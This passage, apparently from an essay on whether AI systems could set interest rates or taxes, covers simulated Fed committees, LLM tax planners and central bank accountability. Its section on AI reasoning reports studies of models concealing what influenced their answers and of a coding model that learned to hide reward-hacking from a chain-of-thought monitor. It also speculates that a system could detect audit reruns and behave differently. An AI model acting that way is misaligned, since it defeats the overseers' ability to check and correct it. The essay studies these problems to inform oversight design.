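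Each copy first recommended a rate. The copy playing the chair then opened a discussion of the economy, and in a second round members stated the rates they favoured. The chair proposed a rate and the others voted. If most of the committee dissented, the outcome was the median of the members' preferred rates.

Kazinnik and Sinclair simulated 218 Fed meetings from February 2000 to June 2026. Before each meeting, they reset the simulation to the Fed's actual interest rate so that errors would not carry over to the next. The average error was 8.3 basis points (0.083 percentage points), and the simulation correctly predicted whether the Fed would raise, cut or hold the rate at 91 percent of meetings.

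| Forecast | Average error, all 218 meetings (basis points) | Average error, 74 meetings when the Fed changed the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated committee | 8.3 | 12.8 |
| The same members' opinions, combined by a formula | 7.5 | 13.6 |
| No change at any meeting | 12.6 | 37.0 |
| Taylor's formula | 39.6 | 35.0 |

GPT-4o's training data includes a great deal about these meetings. When Kazinnik and Sinclair asked the model to recall the Fed's decisions without giving it economic data, it could state the rate change for 97 percent of the meetings. They give two reasons for thinking that the simulation did not rely on this recall. First, the simulation's average error was 8.2 basis points for the 196 meetings before the training data ended in October 2023 and 9.1 for the 22 meetings afterwards, a difference small enough to be chance. Second, nine of its ten largest errors came at meetings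 whose outcome the model could recall, such as the emergency cut of March 2020.

The first reason is weaker than it looks, because the later meetings were easier to predict. The Fed never raised its rate during those 22 meetings and cut it by 1.75 percentage points in total, so a forecast of no change would have been wrong by about 8 basis points on average, slightly less than the simulation. For the earlier meetings, the same forecast would have been wrong by about 13 basis points on average, and the simulation was clearly better. The 22 meetings are too few to prove that memory helped, and the simulation predicted the direction of policy at least as well as a no-change forecast over roughly the same period. But those meetings provide little evidence that the simulation can forecast decisions it has never read about.

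Kazinnik and Sinclair agree that forecasts made in advance are the best test, and they have begun to record them. An earlier version of their simulation predicted a cut for April 2026 and a rise for June, and the Fed did neither. A corrected version matches both decisions, but they ran it after the decisions were known.

Even a system that perfectly predicted the Fed's decisions would not have shown that it could set good policy. In January 2022, with consumer prices rising at about 7 percent a year, the Fed left its rate near zero. The simulated committee chose 0.42 percent, and the test counted this among its twelve largest errors, although many economists now think the Fed waited too long to raise rates. Later that year, the simulated committee chose half-point rises when the Fed chose three-quarters of a point. The test counts that as an error too, but it does not measure which choice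 would have been better for the country.

### Pressure and membership in the simulated committee

Kazinnik and Sinclair also used the simulation for experiments that nobody could run on the real Fed. In one, the president wanted the committee to cut the rate by one percentage point, to 2.625 percent, at its July 2026 meeting. When the president influenced only the chair, the committee voted down the chair's proposal and the outcome barely changed, even if the chair proposed the full cut. When the president campaigned in public, so that every member knew of the demand, the committee's decision moved about 10 basis points towards it. A public demand for a one-point rise moved the decision up by about 11 basis points.

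Kazinnik and Sinclair conclude that voting rules can block a captured chair but cannot stop pressure from changing what members want. They see the same pattern in Nixon's campaign against Burns, which they think worked by changing the beliefs of Burns and his colleagues. The result for the chair is partly due to the design, because they wrote the rule that a rejected proposal gives way to the median, so the simulated members had only to dissent. The finding about public pressure is more relevant to using an AI system to set interest rates, because the pressure contained no new economic information. A language model setting rates might respond in the same way to a loud demand in the news it read.

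In another experiment, the economy had rising unemployment and persistent inflation. After four meetings, the interest rate was 4.06 percent when four of the twelve members were replaced with officials known for fighting inflation, and 2.38 percent when they were replaced with officials known for protecting jobs. Changing the chair made no measurable difference. Telling the committee to care only about inflation raised the rate by about 6 basis points at a typical meeting in 2021 and 2022. Kazinnik and Sinclair infer that appointments matter far more than the wording of the mandate.

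The comparison exaggerates the gap between the effects of membership and the mandate. The effect of membership built up over four meetings, each starting where the last had finished, while the researchers measured the effect of the mandate one meeting at a time. At the first meeting, the two groups of replacements differed by only 37 basis points. The results also depend on how the researchers described each official. In an earlier version, the copy playing Kevin Warsh sided with the members who wanted cuts. After the researchers gave the copies fuller descriptions, it took a position in the middle, and the committee's reaction to an oil shock shrank to about a tenth of its earlier size. A government that used a language model this way would have to treat the description of the model's character as part of the mandate.

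Discussion helped members of the simulated committee agree but did not make their forecasts more accurate. The average error without discussion was 8.0 basis points. Removing either the round on the state of the economy or the chair's opening remarks raised dissent by about 40 percent.

### Designing taxes for simulated workers

Researchers who test tax design have to specify how much weight to give equality. The best-known early test was *The AI Economist*, which Stephan Zheng and colleagues published in 2022. Their simulated workers, some more skilled than others, gathered wood and stone on a map, traded them and built houses for income. The workers learned by trial and error how to earn more with less effort, while a planner learned which tax rate to set in each income bracket. Zheng's team trained them together because each side's learning changed the problem the other faced.

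The planner's main score was total income multiplied by a measure of equality between 0 and 1. If total income is 100 and equality is 0.5, the score is 50. A tax that reduces income to 90 but raises equality to 0.6 scores higher, at 54. A 2020 version of the paper reported a score 16 percent better than that of a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which bases tax rates on how strongly people's earnings respond to them. The planner did well even though some workers had learned to avoid taxes by shifting income between tax periods.

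*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced these workers with language models. One hundred copies of Llama, a model from Meta, played people whose jobs, ages and incomes matched American census data. One played an entrepreneur who saw high taxes as a punishment for success. Each worker chose how many hours to work, and the government shared out the tax revenue equally. At the start of each simulated tax year, a planner, also a language model, could change the rate in each of seven tax brackets by up to 20 percentage points. It used the results of earlier tax schedules to look for a better one.

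When the tax year lasted 8 rounds, workers had no time to adjust and the planner reached 62 percent of the best welfare score. With 128 rounds it reached 90 percent, and longer years brought no further gain. A real government would have to wait much longer to see how people responded, and other things would change in the meantime.

Reported welfare rose by 93 percent under the AI planner and by 114 percent under a tuned version of Saez's formula. The tuned formula needed the planner's solution as a starting point, so the two methods seem to work best together. The percentages mean little because a utility score has no natural zero. Adding the same positive number to everyone's score would shrink the percentage without changing how anyone lived.

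The welfare formula also has a flaw that would matter outside a simulation. It divides each person's wellbeing by their income before tax so that poorer people count for more, which means the planner can sometimes raise its score by making people earn less. Suppose a woman earns $50,000 and has a wellbeing score of 10. She contributes 10 ÷ 50, or 0.2. If a higher tax makes her work less, earn $40,000 and fall to a score of 9, she contributes 9 ÷ 40, or 0.225. The planner's score rises even though she is worse off. Incomes before tax stayed stable in the simulation, so the planner does not seem to have exploited this. But the formula looks like a simple preference for the poor, and a legislator could easily vote for it without noticing the flaw.

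### Do these planners keep their promises?

None of these experiments tests whether an AI system can make a promise that people believe. In the *LLM Economist*, workers see the tax rates before they choose their hours. Their skills are fixed and they make no long-term investments, so they never have to guess future rates, and time inconsistency has little chance to arise.

If workers could train to raise their earnings, the planner would have an incentive to raise taxes once they had trained, just as a government has an incentive to raise taxes on factories once firms have built them. Karten and colleagues fix the rates within each tax year, which commits the planner for that year, but it can change them when the year ends. In one version, workers can also vote every year to replace the planner, which gives them more control but makes a promise about future taxes harder to keep.

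The interest-rate studies avoid the problem in a different way. In Hinterlang and Tänzer's simulated economy, the public behaves the same way whatever rule the central bank adopts. They accept that real people might change their expectations, but think the effect would be small because the Fed already had a similar policy. Their score also rewards the program for keeping output at its normal level, which removes the temptation that produces the inflation bias. A program told to aim for output 4 percent above normal might learn to surprise the simulated public with inflation again and again, which would produce excellent results in the simulation but fail in a real economy.

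In about ten of the eleven other models, people do anticipate policy, but the tests in those models assume that the central bank will always follow the same rule. An AI system that kept learning after it was put in charge would break that assumption, because it would change its policy after people had acted on the old one.

A better test would let the simulated public learn too, and check whether it came to trust the system. Economists have some of the tools for this. In *Deep reinforcement learning in a monetary model*, Chen, Cont and colleagues (2025) propose reinforcement learning as a way to model people who are not perfectly rational, and in an earlier version of the paper the learners were households. Researchers could put such households in an economy with an AI central bank, let the bank change its rule without warning, and measure how much inflation the households came to expect.

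### What governments have handed over

By late 2026, central banks were using AI for forecasting and analysis, but committees still set interest rates. The Bundesbank, where Hinterlang works, published her paper with Tänzer only as a discussion paper expressing the authors' own views. Rawat's chapter on practical uses of reinforcement learning covers recommendations, advertising auctions, pricing and stock control. He discusses policy design in his chapter on economic models instead.

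Governments let formulas change taxes. The United States has adjusted its income tax brackets for inflation automatically since 1985, without a yearly vote. But that formula leaves no room for discretion, and Congress can read it. Automation has gone further in administration, sometimes with bad results. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, used software to spread welfare recipients' annual incomes evenly across the year and demanded repayments from many who owed nothing. The government later conceded that the method was unlawful. The software was crude, and ministers and officials had chosen to rely on it.

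Albania went furthest in giving an AI system a government title. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an AI assistant that had been helping citizens use online government services, as a minister responsible for public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. He said it would make public tenders free of corruption. The opposition called the appointment unconstitutional. The president's decree put Rama in charge of setting up and running the virtual minister, so a person was still legally responsible for what it did.

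That December, a court placed the head of the state agency that had developed Diella under house arrest while prosecutors investigated suspected tender-rigging. The case concerned the agency's officials, not Diella's decisions. But a government that wants software to keep corruption out of its contracts still has to trust the people who build and run it.

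## Do hearings and published reasons hold the agent to account?

Legislators can at least ask for an explanation when a person is legally responsible for a decision, as Albania's prime minister is for Diella. Central bankers once avoided such questions. Montagu Norman, governor of the Bank of England between the world wars, reportedly followed the motto "never explain, never excuse".

*The Central Banking Episteme* (Conti-Brown, 2025) describes how the Fed became more open. The change began under Alan Greenspan, and the Fed resisted it at first. Regular press conferences started in 2011, and Fed chairs now give long television interviews.

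Conti-Brown doubts that these explanations are complete. In 2024 Jerome Powell, then chair of the Fed, told viewers that it never considers politics, which Conti-Brown calls a useful error. Experts with the same training still disagree about things nobody can observe, such as the natural rate of unemployment, so they rely on a story about the economy to justify acting. The choice of story affects who prospers, which makes it political, though he sees almost no sign that it is partisan. If he is right, a central banker can sincerely explain a decision and still leave out the judgment that determined it.

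### What central banks have to disclose

The Federal Reserve Act requires the Fed's chair to testify to Congress twice a year, around 20 February and 20 July (*Section 2B. Appearances Before and Reports to the Congress*). The House and Senate banking committees take turns holding the required hearing, and the other committee may request its own. The Fed also submits a written report on its conduct of monetary policy and the prospects for jobs, prices and production. The requirement dates from a 1978 law, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Monetary Policy Oversight*.

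This routine may have lapsed recently. The Federal Reserve's list of reports and testimony has no entry between June 2025 and July 2026, although a hearing was due in February. The list may be incomplete, but if no hearing took place, Congress went a year without the testimony the law requires.

Members of the European Parliament question the ECB's president every quarter and can send written questions, which the ECB answers in published letters. The Parliament also votes each year on a resolution about the ECB's annual report.

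When inflation is too far from the target, the governor of the Bank of England must write an open letter explaining why, what the Bank is doing about it, how long inflation should take to return to the target, and what trade-off the Bank has made between inflation and output. If inflation is still too far from the target three months later, the governor must write again, and anyone can compare the two letters.

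| What outsiders learn | Federal Reserve | European Central Bank | Bank of England |
|---|---|---|---|
| How each member voted | Published with the decision | Not published | Published with the decision |
| Summary of the discussion | After three weeks | After about four weeks | Published with the decision |
| Fuller record | Transcript after five years | Minutes after 30 years | Partial transcript after eight years |
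| Forecasts | Members' own, four times a year, without names | Staff forecasts, four times a year | The Bank's own, four times a year |

The ECB keeps votes private because the governors of the national central banks sit on its council, and a governor whose vote was public might face pressure at home to vote for the national interest. Publishing votes makes members easier to hold to account but also exposes them to threats.

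### What legislators ask, and what they get

Fraccaroli, Giovannini and Jamet (2020), in *Central Banks in Parliaments*, used software to identify the topics and tone of parliamentary hearings with these three banks from 1999 to 2019. The banks' legal objectives were the main influence on the topics. Hearings covered price stability less when unemployment was higher, and their tone was more negative when inflation was further from the bank's aim. Legislators therefore seem to respond to how well a bank is doing, which is necessary if hearings are to hold it to account.

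In *The European Parliament as an Accountability Forum* (2022), Adina Akbik studied both the questions the Parliament asked the EU's economic institutions and the answers it received. She found that officials mostly explained or defended what they had done and seldom agreed to change it. The low rate of change is hard to interpret, because an official may be right to refuse a change, or may have already avoided a bad policy because a hearing was coming.

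Kevin Warsh's first hearing as Fed chair, on 14 July 2026, shows that questioning can put an official's claim of independence on the record but may not reveal how he would act under pressure. Inflation was 3.5 percent, above the 2 percent target, according to CBS News' *Warsh vows to tackle inflation in first congressional testimony as Fed chairman*. A Democratic member asked whether he worked for President Trump, and Warsh replied, "We're an independent central bank." When another member asked what he would do if the president pressed him or his colleagues over their votes, he declined to discuss hypotheticals and said he would continue to do his job (Avcioglu 2026, *Fed chair says central bank has 'no tolerance' for persistently high inflation*).

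Neither answer gave the committee anything to check. But Warsh also promised that the Fed would preview, explain and debate any change in policy on its $6.7 trillion of assets before making it (Mena, 2026, *Takeaways from Fed Chairman Kevin Warsh's first congressional testimony*). If the Fed sold a large part of those assets without notice, members could quote his promise back to him.

### The transcripts nobody expected to be public

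The best evidence on publishing deliberations comes from an unplanned disclosure at the Fed. Staff had long recorded the rate-setting committee's meetings to help them write the minutes, and members believed that the staff then erased the tapes. Most members learned only in October 1993, when Congress was pressing the Fed to be more open, that the staff had kept transcripts of nearly everything. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and later extended the policy to new ones.

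Researchers can compare meetings where members thought they were speaking privately with meetings where they knew the public would eventually read their words. Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, a 2008 paper by the economist Ellen Meade and the political scientist David Stasavage, examined Federal Reserve meetings from 1989 to 1997. Greenspan proposed an interest rate, the other members responded, and the committee voted. After 1993, members were less likely to disagree with him aloud, even after allowing for the state of the economy. Formal votes did not change. Meade and Stasavage had expected this because the Fed published votes throughout the period, so only the discussion had become more public.

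The votes had never revealed much of the disagreement among committee members. *The FOMC*, Meade's earlier study of the transcripts, found that members disagreed about the short-term interest rate around 30 percent of the time in discussion, but dissented in only 7.5 percent of votes.

In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017) looked for both a benefit and a cost of transparency. Members who expect outsiders to read their words may prepare better (discipline) or may avoid standing out (conformity). Both effects should be stronger for newcomers, who have yet to establish a reputation, so the researchers measured how each member's speech changed and whether it changed more for members with less experience at the Fed.

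The table shows results for the part of the meeting where members discussed what to do about interest rates. The percentages are relative to the average before November 1993.

| What members said | Change for the average member | Extra change for a newcomer, compared with a colleague who had 20 more years at the Fed |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | +45% | +78% |
| Separate statements | −16% | −34% |
| Questions | −29% | −52% |
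| Total words | +30% | No clear difference |

Members spoke at greater length and cited more figures, but asked fewer questions and interrupted less. Newcomers changed most, and their language became less likely to suggest dissent. In the earlier part of the meeting, when members described the economy, newcomers cited more data and covered a wider range of topics, which suggests they had prepared more.

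Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. After 1993 the Fed began to edit the transcripts lightly, which may have removed short interjections. The researchers also repeated their test with a false date for the change, October 1990. Newcomers' use of numbers in the economic discussion rose by about as much as in the real test, although the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Part of the apparent gain in preparation may therefore have had another cause.

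Better preparation could outweigh the harm from conformity. Suppose three committee members each have a 70 percent chance of choosing the right policy, independently of one another. A majority will be right 78 percent of the time. If two members simply follow the first, the committee will be right only 70 percent of the time. But if the first member prepares more and becomes right 80 percent of the time, the committee will do better than the original 78 percent, even though the other two still follow.

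Hansen and colleagues concluded that discipline was probably the stronger effect, because after 1993 other members more often took up the topics that newcomers raised. This is indirect evidence of better decisions, since a topic can be influential without being important.

Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, tried to measure the quality of members' recommendations directly. Using 5,570 recommendations from 1970 to 2008, they built a model in which each member has imperfect information, leans towards higher or lower rates, and wants to look competent and unbiased. Publication made correct recommendations more likely when the economy needed lower rates and less likely when it needed higher ones. Overall, members were right more often, mainly because they held back their own biases to look competent.

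On this account, some of the dissent that disappeared after 1993 was not worth keeping. But the result depends on the model, which has only two states of the economy and two recommendations, and is used to infer which recommendation was right. Real committees often disagree about how much to raise rates, and the right answer may still be unknown years later.

The transcripts also omit any argument that moved outside the meeting. Laurence Meyer, who joined the Fed's board in 1996, recalled that Greenspan used to visit each governor before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. Publishing the transcripts gives members a reason to do more of their persuading beforehand.

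### Two functions of reasons

Published reasons let outsiders check a decision. Suppose a committee raises its interest rate from 4 to 4.25 percent and explains that wages are growing by 5 percent a year. Economists can check the wage figure and argue about whether such growth will raise prices. They can do this even if the committee had a different motive, because the motive doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

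Giving reasons also pushes the committee to be consistent later. If it cites high wage growth when it raises the rate, then raises the rate again after wage growth falls to 3 percent, someone at the next hearing will ask why. The committee may have a good answer, but if it gives a new reason every month, people will stop believing it. If its reasons stay consistent, the public can use them to predict what it will do, which helps make a promise of low inflation credible.

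This second function requires more honesty than the first. A committee that cited wages but really wanted to strengthen the currency could win the argument about this month's decision. Over several years, however, its decisions would follow the exchange rate, and it would mislead anyone who relied on its stated reasons.

An AI system could publish its data, forecast and argument, and outside economists could assess them as they would a central bank's report. Any wrong figure or bad inference they found would be a real fault, regardless of what had happened inside the system.

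An AI system is harder to hold to its past statements. A governor who contradicts last year's testimony may be embarrassed, but a system might have no record of what it published and no concern for its reputation. Its operators could show the system its earlier statements and tell it to follow them or explain any change. A separate program could compare each new decision with the record. These measures would make contradictions easier to spot, but the system could learn to write explanations that sound consistent with earlier ones but are not the basis for its decisions.

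### Do an AI system's reasons match what drove its answer?

Many recent AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning looks like a transcript of how they reached the decision. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what actually led to the answer. They can test this by introducing something to influence the answer and checking whether the model's reasoning mentions it.

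In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured answer A. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25 percent of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 did so 39 percent of the time. Newer models have replaced both, so these rates are no guide to current systems, but they show that fluent reasoning can omit an influence that changed the answer.

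The simulated Fed committee moved slightly towards a president's public demand for a rate cut. If an AI system setting actual interest rates did the same, it might cite only wages and energy prices in its published reasons.

METR pointed out in August 2025 that a model can copy an easy hint without any reasoning, so the hint's absence from the text is not surprising. METR's own experiment was more encouraging. When the model had to work out a hint in several steps, those steps nearly always appeared in its written reasoning. In an interest-rate decision, a system would probably have to write out a complicated forecast of how an oil shock would affect inflation, but political pressure could tilt its judgment without any written steps.

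Written reasoning can also help overseers catch misconduct. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), OpenAI researchers used one model to watch another that was learning to write software. The monitor caught 95 percent of two common kinds of cheating when it could read the second model's reasoning, and 60 percent when it could see only that model's actions. But when the researchers penalised the second model for writing about cheating, it learned to hide its intentions and often continued to cheat.

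The experiment resembles what happened at the Fed after 1993, but the result was worse. Committee members who knew that outsiders would judge their words changed what they said, and some also prepared better. A model trained to produce acceptable reasoning may change only the reasoning. To keep that reasoning informative, a government should therefore not train the model on the public's reaction to it. The government could show the full text to auditors and publish a separate explanation, as the Fed publishes a short summary first and the transcript five years later.

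The usefulness of written reasoning may also change from one model to the next. Monitorability is OpenAI's term for how well an overseer can detect important facts about a model's behaviour, usually by reading its reasoning. In December 2025 OpenAI researchers reported that most of the leading reasoning models they tested were fairly monitorable, and more so when they reasoned for longer. In September 2026 OpenAI stated that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model.

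That is a company's judgment of its own product, but a company has little to gain by announcing that its product has become harder to monitor, which makes the statement more credible. Lower monitorability does not make the reasoning useless. The risk for a central bank is that a new model could forecast better but give less informative reasons, and the bank would have to choose between better forecasts and better explanations.

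### Running the decision again

An official makes each decision once. Drechsel could only estimate the effect of Nixon's pressure on the Fed, and the 1993 studies depend on a change that happened only once. With an AI system, auditors could do an experiment:

1. Save the exact version of the system and everything it received before the decision.
2. Run it many times on the same information to see how much its answer varies by chance.
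3. Change one piece of information and run it again.
4. Compare the effect with the reason that the system published.

Suppose an AI system cuts the interest rate from 4 to 3.75 percent and gives as its reason a rise in unemployment from 4 to 4.5 percent. Auditors rerun the decision 100 times on the original information, and the system makes the same cut 95 times. When they change unemployment back to 4 percent, it still makes the cut in 93 of 100 runs. When they restore the true figure but remove news reports of the president's demand for lower rates, it makes the cut in only 20. The auditors have shown that the system's explanation was wrong without having to understand its internal workings.

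Auditors could also answer questions that officials avoid. Warsh would not discuss how he might respond to political pressure, but a legislator could ask for an AI system to be run with and without that pressure and compare the resulting interest rates. Caputo notes that once people find a fault in an algorithm, they may be able to correct it in ways that are impossible with a person.

Reruns partly answer Rost's worry that every check fails together when the agent is much more capable than its overseers, because an auditor needs less expertise to compare two interest rates than to judge a long economic argument. But auditors still have to think of the right thing to change. If the system has learned to respond to an obscure pattern in bond prices, they may never test for it.

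Reruns can also give misleading results. If high unemployment and falling prices would each have justified a cut, removing either one will leave the decision unchanged, and auditors might wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Changing one figure can also create an economy that could not exist, such as one with very low unemployment but thousands of news reports about layoffs. A capable system might notice this and behave differently than it would in a real decision.

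If anyone could rerun the current system, traders could predict its next decision and lobbyists could search for the kind of news that shifted it most. Parliament could instead give a specialist auditor immediate access and the public delayed access. The operator would also have to keep every version that had made a decision, because testing a replacement would show little about the original.

### Evidence that would settle the matter

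Researchers could collect the specific promises that human central bankers make, such as Warsh's about the Fed's assets, and check how often they keep them. If officials keep promises made in hearings more often than similar promises made in speeches, questioning by legislators probably helps hold them to account. The comparison would have to allow for officials making easier promises when legislators are listening.

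The best test of an AI system's published reasons would be whether they help people predict its later decisions. One group of economists could see the economic data and the system's past decisions, while a second group also saw its reasons. Both groups would then predict the system's decisions in new situations, some with misleading influences such as a president's demand. If the second group did no better, the reasons would not help hold the system to its word, however persuasive they were.

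Researchers could run the same test with the Fed's minutes to measure how informative human reasons are. If the minutes raised the share of correct predictions from 70 to 80 percent, an AI system's reasons would need to improve predictions by a similar amount to be as useful. Researchers would have to test each new version of the system before it took over, and again after several years of real decisions, when it would have faced shocks that nobody had thought to include in the first test.

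## Appointment, removal and reputation

Hearings and published reasons allow scrutiny of a central banker's arguments, while other controls apply to the central banker personally. These include how central bankers are chosen, how long the law lets them serve, and the legal grounds on which the government can remove them. Pay and reputation also matter, and in some countries ministers can overrule the bank without removing anyone.

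### Fourteen-year terms that last about seven

The law gives the Fed's seven governors staggered 14-year terms so that no president can fill the board quickly. If every governor served a full term, a seat would fall vacant every two years, and a president would fill two seats in a four-year term.

Cain (2026), in *By Loyalty and Leverage*, counted 93 departures and found that governors served 7 years on average. Of those who left, 69 percent resigned and only 10 percent reached the end of their terms. With an average tenure of 7 years, one of the board's seven seats opens about once a year, so a president can expect to fill four in a single term. Some of these governors served less time because they joined partway through a predecessor's term, but seats still open at the same rate.

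The Fed's committee structure limits what this achieves. Presidents of regional Federal Reserve banks, whom those banks' boards select, hold five of the twelve votes on interest rates, so four friendly governors are still a minority. A governor can also deny the U.S. president a vacancy by staying on the board. Jerome Powell remained on the board when his time as chair ended in May 2026, according to The Daily Record's *Supreme Court rejects Trump’s unprecedented bid to fire Fed’s Cook* (2026).

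### Do appointments shape votes?

Democrats and Republicans on the committee may vote differently because they disagree about economics or out of loyalty to a president. To separate these explanations, *Partisan Fed* (Pagliuca, 2025) uses the four changes of presidential party between 1992 and 2019. When a Republican succeeds a Democrat as president, the Democrats on the committee keep their opinions but no longer share the president's party. If their votes then change, their economic views cannot be the whole explanation.

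Pagliuca studied 80 committee members over 224 meetings. One measure of their politics used their donations to candidates before joining the Fed, and ran from −1 for giving only to Republicans to 1 for giving only to Democrats. About two-thirds had donated. A second measure used their past political jobs and, for governors, the president who nominated them. Pagliuca used a language model to infer each member's preferred policy from the meeting transcripts.

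Members of the Fed's rate-setting committee who shared the president's party were more likely to favour lower rates. They also overestimated growth and underestimated inflation. For each one-point rise in the committee's average alignment with the president, the interest rate was about 25 basis points lower relative to the Fed staff's recommendation. Members who voted along party lines were more likely to win reappointment or get a political post afterwards.

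Pagliuca concludes that members adjust their votes strategically. Some of the effect could be sincere, since people tend to be more optimistic about the economy when their own party is in power. But aligned members wanted rates 5 or 6 basis points lower than a Taylor-type formula gave using their own forecasts, and optimism does not explain that gap.

The estimate of 25 basis points is for a one-point rise in the committee's average alignment, which would happen if, for example, all twelve voters moved from neutral to fully aligned. Replacing one neutral voter with a fully aligned one raises the average by a twelfth of a point, which implies a rate about 2 basis points lower. The committee-level result rests on only four changes of president, and in 2001 and 2009 the new president arrived around the time of a recession. Comparing the committee with its staff reduces this problem but may not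 remove it.

Presidents also misjudge the people they choose. Trump nominated Kevin Warsh and publicly opposed higher rates, but the committee raised rates four months after Warsh became chair.

Cain distinguishes loyalty, which a president obtains by appointing members of his own party, from leverage, which he can use on anyone already in the job. Cain finds that direct meetings with presidents have influenced the Fed, and gives tentative evidence that pressure through Congress or public opinion has not. Appointments can also be a form of leverage. After Nixon discussed with Arthur Burns the procedures for appointing governors, an adviser told the president this was useful "so that he [Burns] sees that he doesn't have complete control".

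### Two rulings on one day

On 20 August 2025, the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency published a letter accusing Fed governor Lisa Cook of claiming two homes as her main residence to get cheaper mortgages. Within half an hour, Trump posted that she "must resign, now!!!" Five days later he announced that he had fired her. No president had tried to fire a governor in the Fed's 111 years. Cook sued, and a district court kept her in office.

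The government asked the Supreme Court to lift that order. It offered three arguments, and Chief Justice John Roberts rejected all of them in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), writing for a majority of five to four:

- The government said that only the president could decide what counted as cause. Roberts replied that courts must interpret the law, and that the president may not fire a governor "for any reason, or no reason".
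- It said that any concern about a governor's conduct or fitness was enough. Roberts set a "substantial threshold", which depends on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties.
- It said that a court could not keep a governor in office while she contested her removal. Roberts answered that a president could then remove someone without good cause for as long as the case lasted.

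Cook did not win every point. Her lawyers argued that "cause" meant only poor performance in office or ineligibility for it, which would have ended the case because the mortgages were older than her appointment. Roberts found this too strict and asked instead whether the charge truly shows that a governor is unfit or whether the president simply wants a "more congenial" replacement. If any past mistake could serve as a pretext for removal, governors would keep that in mind when they voted.

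Cook kept her job because the law entitled her to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so, and a social media post had given her none of these. The majority did not decide whether she had done anything wrong.

In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled six to three for the president. He had fired two members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, because their service did not fit his priorities. The law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The majority struck down that protection and overruled a 1935 precedent that had shielded independent agencies.

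Roberts wrote this opinion too. He reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who needs officials to act for him, and that voters can hold him responsible for what those officials do only if he can dismiss them. On this view, protecting officials from removal breaks their accountability to the public, whereas defenders of central bank independence regard the same protection as a condition of good policy.

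### Why the Court treated the Fed differently

Roberts based the exception on history. The early United States had two national banks, chartered in 1791 and 1816, and private shareholders chose most of their directors. Alexander Hamilton, the first treasury secretary, had argued that even a suspicion of political control would ruin a national bank's credit. Roberts concluded that the Fed continues this tradition, although it is much more powerful than those banks.

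Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented, saw a "serious tension" between the two rulings and thought the history needed more than a few paragraphs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). Brookings' *Fed independence after Trump v. Cook* argues that the majority was really making a policy judgment, because it feared what would happen if presidents controlled interest rates. That explanation is more convincing than the historical one. The early banks were free of the president largely because they answered to shareholders, and nobody defends the Fed on that ground today.

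If the exception depends on what monetary policy needs, other tasks with the same commitment problem might qualify. If it depends on history, they would need a predecessor from the country's early years, and the Congressional Research Service thinks the Court may look for one. Alan Blinder's tax authority, whose members the president could remove only for cause, would probably not qualify. Placing it in the Fed might not help, because Roberts added that the ruling did not cover new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". American law therefore leaves little room for officials protected from removal to run an AI system that designs taxes.

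The Fed's position may also be weaker because it is unique. Kathryn Judge, a law professor at Columbia University, told AP that the Fed's independence "is not as robust as it was prior to these decisions", because the wider principle of non-political judgment had suffered.

### What has happened since

Roberts noted that the president could try again to remove Cook, and Trump has since done so. By early August the White House was demanding a response from Cook, according to ABC News' *Trump moving forward with attempt to fire Lisa Cook* (2026). *Lisa Cook faces mortgage allegations as Trump renews bid to oust her* (2026) reported that a memorandum of 7 October set up a closed hearing of no more than four hours.

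The Pulse of NH's *Trump announces committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* names the committee's three members: Kevin Hassett, the president's top economic adviser; Andrea Lucas, chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission; and Keith Sonderling, acting head of the Office of Government Ethics. They will tell the president whether they find cause to remove Cook. Her lawyers called the panel "demonstrably biased" (PBS News, *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up*, 2026). The administration first set the hearing for 5 November, then moved it to 14 December. In mid-November, Cook's lawyer wrote that she would not attend unless the terms changed (Talking Points Memo, *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won't Attend 'Unfair Hearing' in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance*, 2026).

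The hearing may satisfy the Court's minimum, since Roberts said that a written exchange alone could be enough. Judges would then have to decide whether the charge meets the substantial threshold. Brookings points out that nobody knows how much they would rely on the committee's version of the facts, or whether Cook could stay in office during that second case.

Presidents have other ways to put pressure on a central banker. The Justice Department opened a criminal investigation into whether Powell had misled Congress about a building renovation. It dropped the case in April 2026, reportedly because a Republican senator refused to help confirm Warsh as Powell's successor until it did. The Senate's power over appointments protected a chair whom the president wanted to replace.

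### Overruling the policy instead of the person

American law gives the president no power to overrule a Federal Reserve interest-rate decision. If he wants lower rates, he must persuade the committee, wait for vacancies or find a reason to remove a member. Where a minister can openly override the central bank, as under New Zealand's 1989 law or Australia's present one, the minister can change policy without accusing an official of fraud.

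This is a good argument for an override, but it holds only if publicity deters ministers. Trump has demanded lower rates in public for years, so having to announce the order would hardly have deterred him. Susanne Lohmann's model depends on a real penalty for overriding the bank, which a law could create by requiring the legislature to confirm the order within a month.

### The same levers on an AI system

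| Lever | For a central banker | Nearest counterpart for an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The government nominates and, in some countries, legislators confirm | An agency chooses a model and a supplier |
| Long, staggered terms | Members outlast governments | A minimum period before anyone may change the objective |
| Removal for cause | Courts can examine the reason | Limits on when anyone may retrain or replace the system |
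| Pay | Rarely depends on results | The supplier's fee |
| Reputation | Members want respect and good jobs later | None for the system; the supplier wants its contract renewed |
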